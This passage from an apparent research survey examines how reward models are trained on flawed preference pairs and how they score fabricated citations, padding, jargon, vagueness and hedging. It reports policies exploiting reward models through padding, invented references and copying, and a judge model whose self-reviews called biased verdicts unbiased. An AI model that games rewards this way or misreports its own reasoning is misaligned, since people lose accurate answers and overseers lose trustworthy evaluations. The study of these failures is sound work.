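Both filters have a serious side effect: a pair with the wrong label also looks hard. If the "flawed" answer is in fact better, a good baseline will score it higher, and the filter will keep the pair because the baseline disagrees with the label. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 pairs, of which 50 have the wrong label, and keeps only those where the baseline disagrees with the label. If the baseline picks the truly better answer equally often in both groups, the result depends on its accuracy:

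| Baseline accuracy | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of wrong labels | Margin with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% | 2.94 |
| 70% | 285 | 35 | 11% | 2.10 |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% | 0.75 |

A more accurate baseline leaves a higher share of wrong labels among the pairs that pass the filter. Also keeping pairs the baseline is uncertain about, as CROME does, should reduce this effect, because more correctly labelled pairs get through. Still, a developer who samples the pairs before filtering would find 5% wrong labels and might then train on a set with 32%. It makes more sense to check labels after filtering, preferably with a model that neither wrote nor filtered the pairs.

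Lu and colleagues select pairs mainly by what is wrong with the rejected solution. They started with about 600,000 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model and removed the empty or broken ones, then the almost perfect ones, then the hopelessly wrong ones, which left about 280,000. From these they built roughly 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in structure or logic. In one example, a solution correctly works out a discounted price of $10.80 and then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from the customer's $20.

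Under these cut-offs, a solution whose only detected fault is a wrong final answer falls just short of the range for hard negatives, because that fault adds 0.25 to its wrongness score. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference can score up to 0.40 for its content, steps and order, so it could count as a hard negative by the cut-offs alone.

The selected pairs nevertheless worked better than random ones. Lu and colleagues tuned three policies of 1.5 billion parameters directly on the pairs and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH. For the policy they had first tuned on worked solutions, the results were:

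| Training pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| Random | 77.1% | 64.1% |
| Selected and weighted | 80.1% | 67.1% |

For all three policies, training on the selected pairs gave scores 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than training on random pairs. Random pairs lowered the MATH score each time, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noisy labels based on the final answer alone. But Lu and colleagues also weighted the selected pairs unequally in the loss, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of weighting. It also doesn't involve a reward model.

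### How wrong should the answer be?

Rao and colleagues injected errors at four levels of severity: minor (a few errors), moderate (a medium number), major (many) and critical (an almost entirely incorrect answer). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on each level using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses marked good or bad without needing pairs. They also had a larger Qwen2.5 model rate the quality of 1,000 flawed answers.

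| Injected errors | Rated quality | Average of seven test scores | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 64.3 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Minor | 7.30 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Major | 6.51 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 45.7 |

Major errors gave the best average score, and critical errors gave almost no improvement. Rao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be recognisable, but that the rest of the answer must still be reasonably good. But nearly three quarters of the gain from major errors comes from two measures of truthfulness, and the GSM8K score fell below the untrained policy's at every level of severity.

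The judge rated the quality of answers with minor injected errors above that of UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected answers, which got 6.87. Developers want hard negatives to rate this well, but the ratings also suggest that a checker asked only about overall quality would miss many small errors.

The same pattern would make sense for a reward model. An almost entirely wrong answer soon stops contributing to the gradient, while a very small error produces a close pair and is more likely to be harmless. But *SeaPO* trains policies directly, so it doesn't show which level is best for a reward model.

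### Pairs that are nearly identical

The tool-calling experiment by Cui and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the flaw is very small. In one of their pairs, the user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The correct response calls one tool for each task. The flawed response is the same except that it also passes the number 4 to the area tool, which doesn't need it.

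The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that failed on these pairs, shows why. It is

−log σ(β[log π(y+)/π_ref(y+) − log π(y−)/π_ref(y−)])

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy, and β is a constant. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Up to the extra argument, the two responses contain the same tokens in the same context, so their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. After it, the contexts differ by a single argument and the contributions nearly cancel. Cui and colleagues also point out that the quantity inside σ stays close to zero, but this can't be what makes the gradient vanish, since the weight there is 0.5.

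The correct calls can also become less likely under this loss, as they did in this experiment, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the log-probability of the correct call falls from −10 to −14 while that of the flawed call falls from −11 to −20. The difference grows from 1 to 6, so the loss improves, but the policy is now about 55 times less likely to produce the correct call.

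Injected errors don't always cause this failure. Rao and colleagues ran DPO with rejected answers that a model had rewritten to include errors, and the average test score was 69.4, compared with 64.8 with UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected answers. The tool-calling data probably failed because so little of each response changed.

Only part of this reasoning applies to a reward model. Its loss has the same form, with the score in place of the log-probability ratio, so the gradients of nearly identical responses still mostly cancel, as Xie and colleagues showed. But a reward model doesn't have to keep the correct response probable. If both scores fall by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. The fall matters only when the two responses are compared with a third, which might now score higher than both.

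Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on the same negatives, and it reached high accuracy in both training and evaluation, so it learned to rank despite the close pairs. However, it gave a high score to an output full of formatting errors and irrelevant code, and reinforcement learning against it failed. This is a reason to keep some easy negatives, since the reward model needs examples that teach it to score gibberish low. Park and colleagues recommend their hard pairs only as a supplement to ordinary preference data.

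## Do reward models learn to reject false statements and fabricated citations?

Park and colleagues followed their own advice and mixed their 8,504 hard pairs with ordinary preference data. They wanted to improve FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training it further on new pairs could have made it lose what it had already learned. So they trained a second reward model on about 71,500 of FsfairX's original pairs plus the flawed ones, then merged the two by interpolating halfway between their parameters. On the fixed pairs of RewardBench, the merged model did better overall but slightly worse on ordinary chat:

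| RewardBench category | Pairs | Original model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 740 | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,968 | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Overall | 3,522 | 85.8% | 89.8% |

The gain in Chat Hard is 71 pairs. As with *Self-Taught Evaluators*, part of it may come from familiarity with LLMBar's recipes, since 419 of the category's 456 pairs come from that test set. Familiarity is less likely to explain the gain in Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code. In Chat, mistakes rose from two to ten.

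Park and colleagues also ran the two models on their 80 test cases for misleading features. The published groups contain 24 to 34 comparisons, but these count every pair twice, once in each order. Since a reward model scores each response separately, the order makes no difference, and the groups really contain 12 to 17 pairs:

| Misleading feature of the worse response | Original model | Merged model |
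|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 14 of 17 (82.4%) |
| Concreteness | 14 of 14 (100%) | 13 of 14 (92.9%) |
| Summarising a text the user never supplied | 7 of 13 (53.8%) | 6 of 13 (46.2%) |
| Continuing the user's text | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Answering a question inside the user's text | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 10 of 12 (83.3%) |
| Familiar knowledge | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

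The drop in concreteness reflects a change in only one pair. The drop in familiar knowledge reflects changes in four pairs, and even if no pair moved the other way, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The improvement on length is harder to attribute to chance because, by the same calculation, seven changes would all go in the same direction one time in 64.

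Concreteness is the group closest to fabricated citations. In one of its pairs, the user asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The worse answer cites a 2019 study for the claim that 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even cure them, while the better answer just recommends exercise. The original model already ranked all 14 concreteness pairs correctly, so the experiment couldn't show any improvement on them.

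Averaging the weights of two reward models can improve performance without any new data, so some of the gain may come from the merging rather than the flawed responses. A fair control would merge FsfairX with a model trained on the same 71,500 pairs but none of the flawed ones. Park and colleagues don't report one.

### What the error pairs contributed

Their experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge are cleaner. Park and colleagues trained it with and without the flawed pairs, then left out each type of flawed pair in turn, with no merging. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench compares the judge's choices with those of people and GPT-4. The first row weights the published subset scores by their size:

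| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| With error pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| With both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

The off-topic pairs improved scores almost only on LLMBar. The error pairs added about four points on each of the other two tests but slightly lowered the LLMBar score when used alone. So reward models seem to learn something from the error pairs that is useful beyond LLMBar-style tests.

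Whether flawed responses teach a judge to reject false statements is less clear. A wrong fact was only one of the five faults that Park and colleagues requested, and they didn't test the five separately. LLMBar includes 47 pairs that *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) classes as confident factual errors. With both types of flawed pair, the judge's accuracy on this group rose from 59.6% to 60.6%, or one more correct comparison out of 94. On the group made with the same method as the off-topic pairs, it rose from 73.4% to 91.8%. Accuracy on the honesty questions in HHH Alignment rose more than on the factual errors, from 76.2% to 83.6%, but that is only nine more correct comparisons out of 122.

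### Using facts the model already has

A reward model's input is only the prompt and the response. It can reject the claim that Ernest Rutherford shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics if its parameters already encode who did, most likely from the training of the language model it was initialized from. Training on a correct and a flawed response about that prize might add that one fact. But developers cannot write a pair for every fact, so the training has to make the score depend more generally on facts the model has already learned.

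A language model does seem to hold usable information about whether a statement is true. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. The classifier works much like a reward model's linear layer. Its training data were 4,026 true and false statements made from science questions and questions about popular misconceptions. On held-out statements, it scored a true statement above a false one 94.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

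The same classifier failed on citations. Naboulsi applied it to 4,587 citations that Tülu 3 wrote, about half of them fabricated. It scored a real citation above a fabricated one only 43.4% of the time, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels did about as well. A new classifier trained on citations and tested on citations from other questions reached 88.6%.

This suggests that training on pairs with wrong facts won't be enough to make a reward model reject fabricated citations, and that a developer needs pairs for both kinds of error. The evidence is indirect, because reward-model training also changes the layers beneath the linear one, which might help the model generalize from wrong facts to fabricated citations. The 88.6% was also measured on citations that the model itself wrote. The classifier may have detected how familiar a reference was to Tülu 3, in which case it would probably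 reject a real but little-known paper cited by someone else.

### Why citations raise scores

An annotator can easily see that an answer cites a study, but has to search to find out whether the study exists. If annotators rarely search, and better answers tend to cite more, citations become a superficial feature that raises the reward model's scores, much like length or bold type. The same applies to exact figures, named institutions and technical terms.

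Researchers have studied this authority bias mostly in model judges. *CALM*, one of the earlier studies surveyed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), measured it alongside eleven other biases. It persists in more recent judges. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, leaving the correct answers plain. In a separate test, they gave the wrong answers an assertive tone and the correct ones a hesitant tone. Both tests used 500 examples built from TruthfulQA. The judges picked the correct answer this often:

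| Judge | Invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

The judges rarely preferred wrong answers written in an assertive tone, so a lack of knowledge about the correct answers can't explain most of their mistakes with invented citations. Warning the judge about authority bias before showing it the answers worked well, but only the wrong answers contained added citations. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, so the improvement doesn't show that the judges could distinguish invented references from real ones.

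Yin and colleagues also asked each judge to review its first verdict for bias, which helped less than the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes this way and 62 with the warning. Its reviews typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

Even a label outside the answer can affect which answer a model prefers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o judged pairs of answers labelled as coming from an expert or an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed how often it picked the first answer by 18 percentage points, and the judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

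Naboulsi trained a toy preference model on only four surface features of an answer: how many citations it has, how well they follow standard formats, how plausible their authors look, and how plausible their venues look. The preference model favoured answers from a fully trained chat model over those from the corresponding base model in 86% of pairs. It scored 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations as ties, so it relied mainly on the number of citations. The experiment shows what a reward based on these features would favour, but real reward models may behave differently.

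The experiment also does not show that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi tracked three open models through successive training stages and found that most of the increase in fabricated citations had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training added less. A policy may therefore start inventing references before a reward model has scored anything, and the reward model then needs to avoid encouraging it.

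### How reward models score invented case law

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories: 419 from LLMBar and 784 new ones on law, policy and compliance. For the new pairs, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one type of fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones.

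Three of the subcategories bear on false statements and false authority. In one, the flawed answer cites court cases that don't exist. In another, it adds citations that don't support the answer, such as famous cases from a different area of law. The third is the group of confident factual errors from LLMBar. The table gives the share of held-out pairs in which each reward model scored the sound answer higher:

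| Reward model | Invented cases (62 pairs) | Unsupportive citations (67 pairs) | Confident factual errors (47 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 33.9% | 46.3% | 63.8% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 93.5% | 95.5% | 80.9% |
| GRM, 3B | 43.5% | 53.7% | 74.5% |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 85.5% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 90.3% | 76.1% | 61.7% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 83.9% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Skywork V1, 8B | 85.5% | 71.6% | 80.9% |
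| InternLM2, 20B | 98.4% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Two of the eight reward models preferred the invented cases in more than half of the pairs, and the smallest did so in about two thirds. Model size doesn't explain much, since the second-smallest model was one of the best at rejecting invented cases. All eight did better than chance on confident factual errors, but none got more than 81% right.

A high score for invented cases is hard to interpret because a reward model can rank the pairs correctly without detecting the invention. In Liu and colleagues' example pair, a tenant asks about defences against eviction. The sound answer cites nothing, while the flawed one cites an invented Pennsylvania case and a section of another state's law, the California Civil Code. A reward model that penalized all legal citations would rank this pair correctly. So would one that rewarded completeness, because the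 flawed answer omits most of the procedural steps the tenant asked for. Since the rewriting keeps the length roughly constant, adding a citation means removing other content.

### Invented or merely obscure

Marie and Pierre Curie announced polonium in 1898 in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, volume 127, page 175. An answer that cited volume 131, page 482 instead would look just as convincing. A reward model can tell the two citations apart only if it has learned the real one from its training data. It probably has for a famous paper, but an obscure paper that wasn't in the data looks the same as an invented one.

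Whether a reward model learns to reject fabricated citations depends on its training pairs. If the chosen answers have no citations and the rejected ones have invented citations, the model can rank every pair correctly by penalising all citations. A policy trained against it would then learn to leave out its sources, including the good ones.

Putting a real citation in the chosen answer and an invented one in the rejected answer removes that shortcut. But it also makes the pairs harder, and sometimes impossible. Suppose the reward model recognises a share q of the real citations and can only guess when it recognises neither. Its best possible accuracy is

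q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

If a reward model recognises 30% of the real citations, its accuracy can't exceed 65% on pairs whose chosen answers cite real sources, but it can reach 100% on pairs whose chosen answers have no citations. A developer who compared the two training sets by accuracy on test pairs of the same kind as each set would therefore pick the one with uncited chosen answers, even though it is the worse set.

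Real-versus-invented pairs also teach the reward model to favour references it recognises. The policy could exploit this by citing famous works whether or not they support the claim. A balanced training set would need several kinds of pair:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Easiest way to rank the pair |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Invented citation | Penalise all citations |
| Real citation | Invented citation | Favour familiar references |
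| Real citation that supports the claim | Real citation on another subject | Compare the citation with the claim |
| True claim with a real citation | False claim with the same citation | Judge the claim |

AuthorityBench, the test set used in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), is a useful example of this kind of balance. Its 220,564 prompts combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal numbers. The results describe how seven language models respond to the claims, not how reward models score them. Fabricated citations made all seven models more likely to respond wrongly to true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations had the same effect on six of the seven, by 3 to 16 points.

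Citations apparently made some models doubt true claims they would otherwise have accepted, whereas models that merely deferred to authority should have done better on true claims with citations attached. Some of this doubt may be reasonable, because Khurana and colleagues paired half of the claims with citations from a different field. Still, a badly balanced set of flawed responses could reinforce this kind of distrust.

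Fabricated citations for the rejected answers are easy to get. When Naboulsi asked open chat models based on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 for sources, an estimated 74% of their answers contained at least one fabricated citation. Because a policy wrote them, these citations also resemble what the reward model will later score. Confirming that the citations in the chosen answers are real and relevant takes more work.

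### Training on false authority, and editing it out

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all eight reward models on 157 flawed pairs from their legal categories, 57 of them with false authority, mixed with 785 ordinary pairs. They compared fine-tuning with HARVE, which changes only the final linear layer, without gradient training.

Write the score as r = w · h, where h is the internal representation and w is the list of weights in the final layer. For each of the three or four subcategories on which a model does worst, HARVE takes the training pairs where the flawed answer scored higher. It computes the average difference in representation between the flawed and the sound answers, d. It then removes from w the part that lies in the space spanned by these differences:

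w′ = w − αPw

Here P is the projection onto that space and α sets the strength of the edit. Since P leaves d unchanged, it follows that

w′ · d = (1 − α)(w · d)

The quantity w · d is the average lead of the flawed answers in those pairs. An edit with α = 1 removes this lead, and a larger α reverses it. If the flawed answers led by 2 points on average, an edit with α = 1.25 would put them 0.5 points behind. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edit reversed the average lead in every model.

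In the targeted subcategories, the edit raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 15 to 36 percentage points. The results for false authority as a whole, which also includes answers padded with legal jargon, are more mixed:

| Reward model | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 56.6% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 89.9% | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| GRM, 3B | 55.1% | 61.6% | 72.7% |
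| Skywork V2, 3B | 78.3% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 83.8% | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Skywork V1, 8B | 72.2% | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning improved all eight models by 1 to 11 points. This is encouraging because the training used so few flawed pairs and only roughly 180 updates, with the final layer frozen. It is also the most direct evidence here that flawed responses can teach a reward model to reject false authority.

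Editing did better than fine-tuning for five of the eight models and lowered the score for two. Those two were the smaller InternLM2, whose edit didn't target false authority, and FsfairX, for which Liu and colleagues had only three pairs to estimate the direction for unsupportive citations. Their results table shows small declines in the untargeted subcategories for three models, although they write that the edit improved these subcategories for every model.

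Both methods may have made the reward models more suspicious of citations in general. The edit acts on average differences between the flawed and sound answers, and in pairs like the tenant example, only the flawed answer cites anything. Liu and colleagues found that their directions overlapped with a general direction for longer, more elaborate answers (average cosine similarity 0.40). Removing only the overlapping part, or only the rest, worked much less well than removing both. A simple test for suspicion of citations would be to add correct, relevant citations to the sound answers and see whether their scores fall. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test, and they measured only ranking accuracy, without optimising a policy against the edited models.

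### Looking references up

A developer can also let the evaluator check external sources. Naboulsi checked 40,840 citations, first in databases of papers and court decisions. On a sample of 50 citations, the database results matched his hand labels only 46% of the time, because the lookups couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one the databases don't cover. A language model then searched the web for the citations the databases hadn't confirmed, which raised agreement to 96%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so labeling every citation real would have matched his labels 88% of the time.

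On a harder sample of 150 citations, the combined procedure was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling every citation real. It caught 78% of the fabricated citations, but 22% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real. A reward that subtracted points for every flagged citation would therefore penalize the policy for many real ones.

The search model's verdicts also drifted. It labeled 37% of citations as fabricated early in the run and 49% later, although the mix of questions and models had hardly changed. In reinforcement learning, a shift like that would change what the policy is rewarded for partway through training.

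Searching during training would be expensive too. The fully trained chat models in Naboulsi's study wrote about 1.4 citations per answer, and the databases did not confirm 78% of all citations. At those rates, a training run that scored a million answers would leave about 1.1 million citations for a language model to check by web search. Checking references once, while building the preference pairs, costs far less and makes the labels more reliable, but the reward model still has to score answers with new references from the text alone.

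A real reference may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Naboulsi had planned to count such citations, but the procedure recorded none, probably because it could confirm that a work existed more easily than it could check its contents.

Support is easier to check when the user or a search system has supplied the source, because the evaluator can compare each sentence with it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines a reward based on this kind of check. The checker rarely marked copied sentences as unsupported, so among answers to the same question, those that copied more received more reward. This held for every model and document collection in the study. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore reinforces copying, even when the checker correctly judges that the source supports each copied sentence.

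## Do reward models learn to reject padding, vagueness and hedging?

A false statement makes almost any answer worse, but length, technical terms and expressions of doubt are flaws only in some answers. A longer answer may be more complete, and "I'm not sure" may be the most useful part of an answer that turns out to be wrong. A reward model therefore has to learn when these features are defects, which is hard to teach with pairs where they appear only in the rejected answer.

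### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly reward models favour length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, and then tried to train these preferences away. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where a user needs specifics. The researchers paired each rewritten answer with a version that had less of the feature, and three people voted on each pair.

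The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A good reward model has a miscalibration rate near zero and a skew rate that matches people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection. The models disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. They chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 48%, compared with 21% for people. The models mostly agreed with people about structure, and both strongly favoured the structured answer.

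When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

The features partly overlap. The paper's example of a vague answer divides its text under labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", so a reward model might score it highly for its structure.

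### Writing the defect into the rejected answer

To make training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. GPT-4o then added the feature to the answer that annotators had rejected, and the chosen answer stayed the same. The label is fairly likely to stay correct, because if annotators preferred answer A to answer B, and padding doesn't improve B, then A is also better than the padded B.

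Adding the feature to a copy of A would isolate it better, but the label would be correct only if the feature always made answers worse. Most of the labels for structure would be wrong because people usually preferred the structured version.

The safer pairs are also easier for the reward model to rank. Suppose it scores A three points above B and gives any answer an extra point for being vague. Pairing A with a vague B gives a margin of 2 and a gradient weight of 0.12, while pairing A with a vague copy of A gives a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, about six times as much. The reward model can also use any of the original differences between A and B to rank the easier pair correctly, without learning anything about vagueness.

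Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models separately for each feature, using 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's, ignoring its direction, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. All of these results describe rankings of fixed pairs, and the changes in percentage points vary a lot by feature:

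| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, even though both came from the same pairs. Still, there is only weak evidence that the reward models learned to reject padding in the right places.

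Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Before training, the reward models were about as skewed as people on structure and less skewed on flattery, so there was no excess preference to remove. A developer who measured the skew first would have left both features out of the training.

Reward models can also learn to reject several of these flaws at once. After training on 500 pairs for each flaw, miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, and RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

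### Why so much disagreement remained

A reward model can prefer long answers as often as people do and still prefer them in the wrong pairs. People chose the longer answer in 34% of pairs. If a reward model also chose it in 34%, but independently of people's choices, the two would disagree in 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 45% of pairs. Training on the rewritten pairs can lower the model's overall preference for length, but those pairs contain no examples where length helps. This may be why the skew toward longer answers fell by 15 points while miscalibration barely changed.

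The human votes are also noisy. From the published agreement rates, one can work out how often all three voters agreed, among the pairs with a clear majority:

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 (57%) |
| Structure | 95 | 40 (42%) |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 (32%) |
| Flattery | 85 | 19 (22%) |
| Length | 89 | 14 (16%) |

Three people choosing between two responses at random would all agree 25% of the time, and less often if they could also declare a tie, as these voters could. The majority vote on length is therefore an unreliable standard, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it. The votes on vagueness are more consistent, but three of the paper's authors cast them because the questions required expertise. So the largest improvement, which was on vagueness, is in agreement with the people who designed the experiment.

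The fine-tuning also used a maximum length of 512 tokens, so the reward models may never have processed the ends of the longest answers.

### Too little patience for long answers

Best-of-N sampling can select responses that exploit the reward model, for example through padding. In one case from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the reward model scored a long answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning higher than 99.8% of all responses, even though the answer was wrong and ignored the required format.

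But reward models can also learn to penalize length too much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct answer and a wrong one, and had a language model pad the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after, while the wrong answers averaged 184. A good reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

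An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, ranked the correct answer above the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer reward models did the opposite and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, which apparently left a preference for brevity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar results from 2025, in which balancing the lengths in preference data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

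Fein and colleagues then removed the direction associated with length from the reward models' internal representations, an edit similar to HARVE. When the edited models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. There was little room for improvement because, among answers to the same question, score and length were only weakly correlated before the edit. A version of the edit fitted to chat prompts improved length-adjusted win rates for chat answers on four of the five models.

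### Hedging and the bias against doubt

Vagueness and hedging both make an answer harder to fault. "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in the early twentieth century" is vague because it leaves out the year. "I think she won it in 1911" is hedged, but it gives the user a year to look up and a reason to check it. Adding correct specifics always improves a vague answer, but removing a hedge helps only if the confidence is justified.

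If a developer treats every hedge as a defect, the reward model learns to penalise doubt even when it is warranted. Reward models already tend to do this. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used the DeBERTa reward model to score different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means the plain version would win 99.7% of comparisons.

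The human preferences behind such scores are much milder. In four datasets that the reward model's developers had used, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators were penalizing doubt more than rewarding certainty. The reward model seems to have learned a large penalty for hedging from this small difference.

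This penalty encourages overconfidence because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia experiment, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. In another experiment, participants played 50 rounds with an assistant that gave five confident wrong answers early on. In the rounds where its wording was reliable, they made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for participants whose assistant had instead hedged on correct answers early on. Unwarranted confidence did more lasting damage than unwarranted hedging, though each group had only 25 people.

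The bias also appears in newer reward models. All five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

### Which pairs teach calibrated wording?

Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie won her chemistry prize. The answer may be right or wrong, and its wording confident or hedged. Fein and colleagues propose the following ranking, to which example scores have been added:

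| Answer | Wording | Example | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confident | "She won it in 1911." | 3 |
| Right | Hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1911." | 2 |
| Wrong | Hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1921." | 0 |
| Wrong | Confident | "She won it in 1921." | −1 |

A reward model cannot produce this ranking by adding a fixed number of points for a right answer and a fixed number for confident wording. The top two rows require confidence to raise the score, and the bottom two require it to lower the score. Write R = 1 for a right answer, C = 1 for confident wording, and 0 otherwise. The score then needs a term that depends on both:

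score = aR + bC + cRC, with a > 0, b < 0 and b + c > 0

The scores in the table come from a = 2, b = −1 and c = 2. The four answers give six possible preference pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | What ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | Right, hedged | Favouring confidence |
| Wrong, hedged | Wrong, confident | Favouring doubt |
| Right, confident | Wrong, confident | Judging the answer |
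| Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Judging the answer |
| Right, confident | Wrong, hedged | Judging the answer or favouring confidence |
| Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Judging the answer or favouring doubt |

A reward model learns to prefer calibrated wording from pairs that give the same answer with different amounts of hedging. The training set needs such pairs for both right and wrong answers. If all the answers were right, the model could rank every pair correctly by penalising hedges. Including wrong answers means it has to consider whether the answer is right when it scores the wording.

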